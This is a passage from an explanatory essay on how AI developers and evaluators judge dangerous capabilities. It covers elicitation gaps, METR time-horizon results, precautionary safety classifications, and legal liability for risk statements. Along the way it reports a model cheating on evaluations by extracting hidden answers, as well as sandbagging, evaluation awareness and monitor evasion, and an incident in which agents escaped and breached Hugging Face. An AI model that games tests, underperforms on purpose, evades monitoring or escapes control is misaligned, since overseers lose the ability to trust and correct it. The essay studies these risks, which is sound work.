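A search by people who adapt their attacks is therefore better evidence about safeguards than a large fixed set of prompts. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. This continues the search after release, but the results come too late to inform the release decision.

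### Why testers miss abilities

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what it could do with the best prompts, tools and training. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because the best method may not exist yet, but testers can compare the methods they have.

When Anthropic ran a version of ExploitBench in which the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, the average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Time limits also affect results. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Claude Mythos 5 on two cyber tests with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours. Testers who stopped after two hours would have thought the two models were about equally capable.

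METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR recalculated this figure in several ways:

| Method | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 h |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
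| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min |

If METR had used OpenAI's own scaffold, it would have measured less than half of what the model could do with METR's. The other two changes raised the result by 28% and 42%. Both results are well within the standard method's 95% interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR did not think any of the changes would affect its conclusions.

Seven months later, these choices mattered far more. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, so its own search gave it little evidence.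 It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, mainly because of other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

New tools can also widen the gap after testing ends, so a search that was thorough at the time can miss what users later achieve with them. An experimental scaffold more than doubled the speedup that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on one coding task. Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation for Opus 4.

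A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI found models can do this when prompted to, but had no evidence by December 2025 that they did it spontaneously. AISI has also tested ten methods for detecting it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 says its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging". The same card ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor", so a search for sandbagging may be least reliable for the models most capable of it.

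Monitoring is one of the main ways to check whether a failed test is genuine. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews in May 2026 to examine how oversight might get worse. In December, AISI reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee and that other methods could not yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning.

A search that finds nothing can also be misleading if the model knows it is being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had been able to catch it, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved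 much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

By Bayes' rule, a clean test record can make it more likely that a model has dangerous goals. Suppose a model without dangerous goals would misbehave openly in 70% of test programmes and have a clean record in the other 30%, while a model with dangerous goals would recognise the tests and have a clean record in 60%. A clean record is then twice as likely if the model has dangerous goals, so it doubles the odds that it does. If the dangerous model couldn't recognise tests and had a clean record only 5% of the time, the same record would cut those odds to a sixth.

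### What a non-significant result excludes

Researchers also search for effects by running controlled trials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly gave 77 of 153 participants access to the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory protocols.

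Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). A company could accurately report that the trial found no significant benefit from AI, and a reader could easily take this to mean that AI didn't help.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, this interval gives a range from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore evidence against AI tripling the success rate, but is compatible with AI doubling it or cutting it by three quarters. If 100 people like the participants set out to make a virus, a rise from 6.6% to 17% would mean about ten more successes.

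So few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the completion rate, the trial would have reached statistical significance only about 30% of the time. Learning only that there was "no significant difference" would therefore lower a 50% credence in a doubling to about 42%. The actual counts are stronger evidence against a doubling, because the AI group did slightly worse.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They decided on this analysis after the trial, which makes it less reliable than the main test. But the AI group had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. The same experiment supports both "no significant difference" and "AI probably helps a little". The second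 statement is more useful for judging risk because it estimates the size of the effect.

The trial also had an elicitation gap. Participants struggled to get accurate answers about molecular cloning, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. More skilled users, or novices with later models, might have done better. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Opus 5.5 as able to help with known biological weapons, so the company's safeguards did not depend on a finding that the model gave no such help.

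### METR's published assumptions

A failed search is easier to judge when the tester lists what must be true for its result to be meaningful. METR began doing this in August 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5, when it tested the model and also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR said the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. The public could not fully check this because METR removed some details and the checklist's specific wording from the published version, as METR's Lucas Sato explained.

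METR was more open in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a table of its assumptions beside a summary of what OpenAI told it:

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assurance, in summary |
|---|---|
| Training did not teach the model to hide relevant information | OpenAI did not suppress relevant abilities or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its abilities fit the trend in computing power, and its reasoning should be no harder to monitor |
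| OpenAI has no evidence that conflicts with METR's results | OpenAI knows of none, and has shared any methods known to improve performance drastically |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or security | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, and some human oversight covers security work |
| METR's upper limit for progress over the next six months is reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about this |

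The third assumption addresses the elicitation gap. An outside tester with limited time cannot know whether the developer has a much better scaffold, but the developer does. If OpenAI later turned out to have held one back, readers could see which part of METR's argument had failed, whereas they would have to guess if METR had said only "we found no sign of the ability".

METR did not verify OpenAI's assurances and assumed for its assessment that they were true. A reader can allow for the chance that some of these assumptions are false. For example, the credence that a model has a dangerous ability might be 3% if all five assumptions hold, and stay at a prior of 20% if any of them fails, because the tests then provide no information. If each assumption independently has a 98% chance of holding, all five hold about 90% of the time, and the overall credence is about 4.6%. If each has a 90%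 chance, all five hold about 59% of the time, and the overall credence rises to about 10%.

METR has continued to describe its sources in later work. For Mythos 5.1, it listed scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a small number of its own tests. METR also reported using a source it could not disclose, which helped it gain confidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers cannot judge how much that source should affect their own credence.

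OpenAI had the right to block publication of any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

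## "Cannot rule out": classifications made as a precaution

In a precautionary classification, a company treats a model as having crossed a threshold, and adds safeguards, because its tests leave open whether the model has a dangerous ability. The company is announcing a decision and may reveal very little about what it believes.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not used for any earlier model. They included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

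Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested.

Anthropic had also largely made the decision before it had this evidence. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to use the stronger safeguards on its next top model even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them, and to start improving them. The decision would therefore be weak evidence about Opus 4's abilities even if Anthropic had published no test results.

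Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed deployment if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Anthropic could not say that Opus 4 was far enough away or that it had passed a threshold. By treating the model as if it had passed the threshold, the company could release it without determining whether it had.

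A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached the threshold from one it only treated as having reached it. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but a precautionary classification leaves Anthropic freer to change its mind. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and doing so would not require it to retract an earlier finding.

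At the same time, Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Evidence of a dangerous ability could refute either judgement, but evidence that Opus 4 was harmless would not have refuted the decision to be careful with it.

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent did about as well on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities as o3, a model that OpenAI had released in April without classifying it as High.

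The new label also changed what OpenAI had to prove. It had argued that earlier models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but for ChatGPT agent it relied on safeguards. Training the model to refuse prevented harmful answers to 88% of the prompts in one test set and 97% in another, and a separate monitor caught 84% in a third. If the two layers missed 12% and 16% of dangerous requests independently, about 2% would get past both. Critics of the release had to dispute figures like these, because OpenAI had not claimed that the agent lacked dangerous abilities.

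### How small a probability justifies the safeguards

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let p be the credence that the model has the ability, H the harm that the safeguards would avoid if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth adding when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

If the harm avoided is 1,000 times the cost of the precautions, a company that weighs one against the other would treat a model as High whenever its credence that the model has the ability is above 0.1%. The classification would be the same at 0.2% and at 90%, so "we treat it as High" implies only that the credence is above 0.1%. "Not High" should mean that the credence is at or below 0.1%, and a company needs very good evidence to be 99.9% sure that a model lacks an ability.

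By this rule, moderate confidence is seldom enough for a negative classification. If "moderately confident that the model lacks X" means 70%, then p is 30%, and omitting the safeguards makes sense only if the harm they would prevent is less than about 3.3 times their cost. That claim would be hard to defend for an ability that could contribute to mass deaths, unless other safeguards already prevented most of the harm.

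H is much smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, because it also depends on how likely someone is to misuse the model and how well the safeguards work. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a capable but unprotected model would raise the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points, and the safeguards would remove half of that increase. H is then $5 billion a year. If the safeguards cost $50 million a year, including the inconvenience to legitimate users, the trigger is 1%. If the model would instead raise the chance by 1 percentage point, the trigger falls to 0.1%. Two people who agree about a model's abilities can therefore disagree about its classification because they expect different numbers of attackers.

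The threshold for a precautionary classification also falls once a company has built the safeguards, since applying them to another model costs less. This may be one reason why such classifications last. A company that will keep its safeguards whatever it finds has less reason to pay for a test that would settle whether the model needs them. In May 2025, Anthropic was still working out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Fourteen months later, it still wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having the equivalent ability.

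A more expensive response should require a higher probability to trigger it. OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If a halt cost 100 times as much as the safeguards in the first example and avoided the same harm, the trigger would rise from 0.1% to 10%. A company could then reasonably decline to treat a model as Critical even if it thought there was a 5% chance that the model was.

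None of the three largest developers publishes a rule like this. Google DeepMind comes closest, because it wants safeguards to be "proportionate with expected impact of a model's risk, thus balancing safety with innovation". For its cyberattack threshold, it argues that stricter security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, since automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model. But it gives no figures for the harm to innovation or for the damage that stricter security would prevent.

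### Who has to show what

The three companies' frameworks differ in who decides and what evidence they consider, but none sets a required level of confidence.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations go to company leaders | The "appropriate governance function" |
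| Basis for "crossed" | Judgement that the model meets the definition | Test results and a judgement of all the evidence | An assessment that indicates the model has reached the level |
| Basis for "not crossed" | The same judgement | Automated tests below preset marks can be enough | An assessment that indicates no level reached |
| If unclear | No general rule | Further testing | Experts assess how close the model is after an early alert |
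| Required confidence | None stated | None stated | None stated |

In 2024 Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, and an inconclusive result did not meet that standard. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such requirement. Anthropic now commits to discussing in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. This change makes little difference at the lower biological threshold, because Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections anyway. It matters more at the higher one, where executives no longer have to show that a model is far from the threshold before concluding that it has not crossed it.

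The policy does recommend a demanding standard once a model crosses a threshold. The developer should make "a strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons, but says it cannot commit to following all its recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the negative finding easier to reach than the decision rule suggests. If a model scores below preset cutoffs on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that the model is not High or Critical and recommend no further action. Yet OpenAI also regards any single measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what users may later achieve with it.

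OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall, meaning that they seldom miss a model that has crossed the High threshold. But recall would have to be extremely high to support "not High" at a trigger of 0.1%. Suppose the committee starts with a 20% credence that a model is High, and the tests catch 95% of such models without false alarms. A result below the marks lowers the credence to about 1.2%, still twelve times the trigger. To lower it to 0.1%, the tests would have to catch about 99.6% of High models. The committee can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming, but it does not have to.

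Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to warn that a model could reach one before the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible if the old threshold was badly placed, but it means a model can trigger an alert without receiving new safeguards.

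Some threshold definitions include a standard of proof. A model reaches Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google can therefore say that a model has not reached this threshold only if it can rule that danger out. Anthropic's misalignment threshold similarly applies when it is "plausible" that AI systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. By contrast, Google's threshold for accelerating AI research requires that a model has already sped up progress substantially, so being unable to rule out acceleration is not enough to cross it.

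### The classifications of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached its lower biological threshold but not the higher one. A model crosses the higher threshold if it lets a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

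The uncertainty matters far more for the higher threshold, because a mistake there may leave out protections that Anthropic thinks such models need, while a mistake at the lower threshold means it protected models that did not need it. For the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

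This response is much less of a burden than halting development, so the trigger for it should be low. If "some uncertainty" meant a 10% chance that the models had crossed the threshold, leaving out the extra protections would make sense only if the harm they would prevent in that case were less than ten times the burden they impose. That could be true if Anthropic's existing safeguards already cover most of the danger. But the same phrase could describe a 0.1% chance, which would make the case for waiting far stronger.

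In August 2026, OpenAI used "cannot rule out" about a threshold that brings much more burdensome requirements. Based on expert assessments and tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Under its definition, a model with these capabilities could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the conclusion on 7 August, the day after OpenAI reached it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

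The framework requires a halt for models that reach Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got there. When Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI had not yet done so, and it paused only some of the work. The phrase "cannot rule out" justified strict security without committing OpenAI to a complete halt, because a model that may have reached a threshold has not necessarily reached it.

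The precautions still delayed training and raised computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Some of these measures were also a response to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so they do not show how much OpenAI would have done for Astra alone.

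On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company now believed the model met the Critical threshold. This was a claim about the model, so evidence that Astra lacked the ability would count against it. The precaution turned out to be justified in this case, but a rule that acts on small probabilities should usually produce false alarms. If most precautionary classifications later proved correct, companies would probably be waiting too long to make them.

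By November, OpenAI was stating its classifications as findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI "determined" that both models met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also found that Astra, but not Sol, was High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Astra was the first model it had released at that level.

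A High rating also implies that the model is not Critical. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve that rating but is "not so confident that they don't", partly because he worries that they recognise tests and might underperform on purpose. He would worry more if OpenAI did not already rate the models Critical in cybersecurity. Under the decision rule, a mistake about biology would matter less because security measures that OpenAI adopts for one danger can already prevent some of the harm that a second set would prevent.

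### How much risk the companies accept

To check a classification against the decision rule, an outsider would need to know how much risk the company is willing to accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in the published policies of twelve companies. They scored each policy from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

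Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which the researchers describe as the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. A score of 25% on their scale means that a company has partially addressed a point with limited information. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The wider category of risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerance, was the weakest of the four they examined:

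| | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Median of twelve companies | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

OpenAI defines the severity of the harm its safeguards must address, but not the probability of that harm it would tolerate. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An online review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, made the same complaint about protections against misuse, finding it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

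The scores measure companies' written policies. A company with careful internal practices would still score badly if its policy was vague, and one that ignored its good promises would score well. Anthropic's scores are based on version 2.2 of its policy, so they do not cover the 2026 rewrite.

Anthropic defends some of the vagueness in its current policy by saying that AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a good reason not to commit to particular tests, but a weaker reason not to state how much risk of mass death the company will accept. That limit is a choice about values, and the company could state it before knowing how to measure the risk.

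### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A claim that a model has not crossed a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy so that the threshold referred to large, top-tier teams instead of an entry-level researcher. The change moved the model from just below the threshold to well below it, though the model's abilities were the same.

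Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because the old one required it to reduce risk to acceptable levels whatever competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This explains why Anthropic made fewer unconditional promises, but not why it needed a higher threshold for automated research, since a company can admit that a model has crossed a threshold and also explain why it will not respond alone.

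In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the research threshold would not apply if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue. The clarification fits that purpose, but it excludes cases where AI already does much of the research and its contribution masks a slowdown elsewhere.

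It can be hard to tell whether changing a threshold weakens it, as the higher biological threshold shows. In 2025 it concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised its wording again in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The current version covers teams much smaller than a state programme, which could make the threshold easier to cross, but the model must replace a world-leading specialist, which could make it harder. An outsider would have to apply the 2025 and current definitions to the same model to find out which effect was larger.

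OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed out that OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act, and he thought that the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from addressing the risk itself.

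Stelling and colleagues give an example from xAI that is harder to defend. The company's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, no longer contained them.

If a company can reword a threshold after seeing the results, "not crossed" becomes weaker evidence. The tests described earlier miss 5% of models with a dangerous ability. If the company would also reword the threshold for half of the models the tests catch, a dangerous model would avoid the classification about 53% of the time. A report of "not crossed" would then lower a 20% credence that a model has the ability only to about 12%, compared with 1.2% under a fixed threshold.

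Companies have legitimate reasons to revise their early guesses. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards at a certain level of autonomy, because it no longer believed that such abilities required them. Stelling and colleagues accept that policies should adapt, but argue that outsiders cannot distinguish adaptation from weakening unless companies record and justify each change. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes with reasons, which also makes its changes easier to criticise than those of less open companies. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but feared that other companies would use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

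OpenAI's next revision of its framework may be stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after the Astra finding and the breach. OpenAI said the new version would combine its safeguards for training and deployment, and it had already begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

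## What a statement of confidence commits a company to in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bans developers of the largest AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. It also bans developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frontier safety frameworks (text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

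Neither ban covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an executive's sincere belief in a baseless rating is not enough. An honest, careful estimate can meet both even if it turns out to be wrong. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators added this exception by amendment and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

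The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). For a company with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large companies like this, although the first ban also applies to smaller developers.

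### Which catastrophe the sentence is about

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

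Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one. A risk can be catastrophic in one sense but not the other. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage and hurt nobody would meet SB 53's damage threshold, but many people would not call it a catastrophe. An authoritarian government's lasting lead in AI, one of the dangers in Anthropic's report, might involve no single incident and so fall outside the law.

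The note would help Anthropic argue that its "very low" ratings were never about the statutory risk. The attorney general could reply that readers can still infer something about the catastrophes SB 53 covers from a rating of all catastrophes. No court has decided between these arguments. Even with the note, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and their results, with each new model.

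SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on likelihood, because it covers only a "material" risk. A company that calls the risk "very low" might therefore mean that there is a small catastrophic risk, or that the risk is too small to meet the legal definition.

### Complaints so far

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, first in February 2026 over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied that accusation and called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

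The second accusation concerned a more specific promise. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It then released three models without publishing their tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

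In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because unfair competition law can also cover conduct that another statute forbids. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. He also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of its agents' escape and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

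OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The assurances in this lawsuit are mostly claims of fact, such as the claim that OpenAI watched its experiments constantly, which is either true or false. "Very low" is an opinion, which is harder to show to be false or misleading.

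### How securities law treats opinions

US securities law has dealt with this problem in detail. The leading case is Omnicare v. Laborers District Council, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Before selling shares to the public, Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, filed a registration statement saying it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

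Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 makes a company liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. Investors do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But starting a sentence with "we believe" does not make it safe. An opinion can still create liability in three ways:

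- **The speaker does not hold it.** "We believe" asserts a fact about the speaker's state of mind, and that fact can be false.
- **It contains a false fact.** The Court imagined a company that believes its televisions have the best resolution because it uses a patented technology its competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, the sentence is untrue even if the belief is sincere.
- **It omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect.** If a company believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer, an investor could be misled about how much work lies behind the opinion.

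The third test does not require a company to disclose all the evidence against its opinion, because investors know that people weigh conflicting evidence to form opinions. In the Court's example, if six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, omitting those doubts would not necessarily mislead anyone. Courts must also read the opinion in context, including any hedges and disclaimers elsewhere in the document.

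### "We believe the risk is very low"

Suppose an AI company writes in a risk report, "we believe the risk is very low". Its only evidence is a survey of ten employees, seven of whom had used the model for less than a day, and the report does not mention the survey.

The sentence would fail the first test if the executives who approved it privately thought the risk was high. This would be hard to prove without a definition of "very low". An executive who had estimated the risk at 5% in an email could say that she considers 5% very low. If the company had defined "very low" as below 1%, the email would be strong evidence against her.

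The sentence passes the second test because it contains no fact apart from the belief. "We believe the risk is very low because our most experienced users agree" would fail, since most of the people surveyed had barely used the model.

The third test is the most dangerous for the company. A reader of a formal risk report would probably expect such a rating to be based on tests of the model, or at least on the views of people who knew it well. Disclosing the survey would remove most of this problem, even though the evidence would be just as weak. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its determination about Claude Opus 4.6 was based mainly on a survey of staff, so readers could judge that basis.

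This example applies Omnicare to SB 53 by analogy, which no court appears to have done. California's courts do not have to follow a decision about federal securities law when they interpret a state law on AI. Section 11 expressly covers omissions, whereas SB 53 refers only to false or misleading statements. Courts in securities cases also consider what a reasonable investor would understand, but SB 53 does not specify whose understanding counts. A biosecurity specialist and a member of the public might expect very different evidence behind the words "very low".

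SB 53's good-faith exception is another difference, because section 11 gives the company that issues the shares no such defence. Even so, a court could face a similar question under SB 53. If the executives sincerely believed the rating, the court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on ten answers from people who mostly didn't know the model. It is unclear from the exception whether the company must prove that this was reasonable or the state must prove that it wasn't.

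Statements about compliance are the closest match to the original case. OpenAI's statement that it is "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 resembles Omnicare's stated belief that its contracts were legal. The third test would depend on what analysis OpenAI had done before making the statement, which public information doesn't establish. If an AI company put its risk rating in a registration statement, section 11 would apply directly rather than by analogy.

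### What the EU asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific than SB 53 about how a company should reach a risk rating. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

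The estimate can be in words or numbers. The Code's examples include a single label such as "moderate", a likelihood of "unlikely" with a "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. The label "very low" alone could therefore be an acceptable format. But the company must also explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed for uncertainty, including the chance that testers failed to elicit the model's full ability. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

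| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of risk | No set content or format | Probability and severity, in words or numbers |
| Basis | Summaries of assessments and results | Detailed justification, including a safety margin |
| What would overturn the conclusion | Not required | Foreseeable conditions |
| Main reader | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

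For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine is €300 million. But the public sees less of the EU's reports. Companies send the full version to the AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders may therefore learn little about the basis for "very low" from the EU's reports, even though its regime is stricter.

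The two regimes also overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for SB 53, follows the Code's stages, with sections on identifying and analysing systemic risks and on "systemic risk acceptance determination".

### Does liability make companies vaguer?

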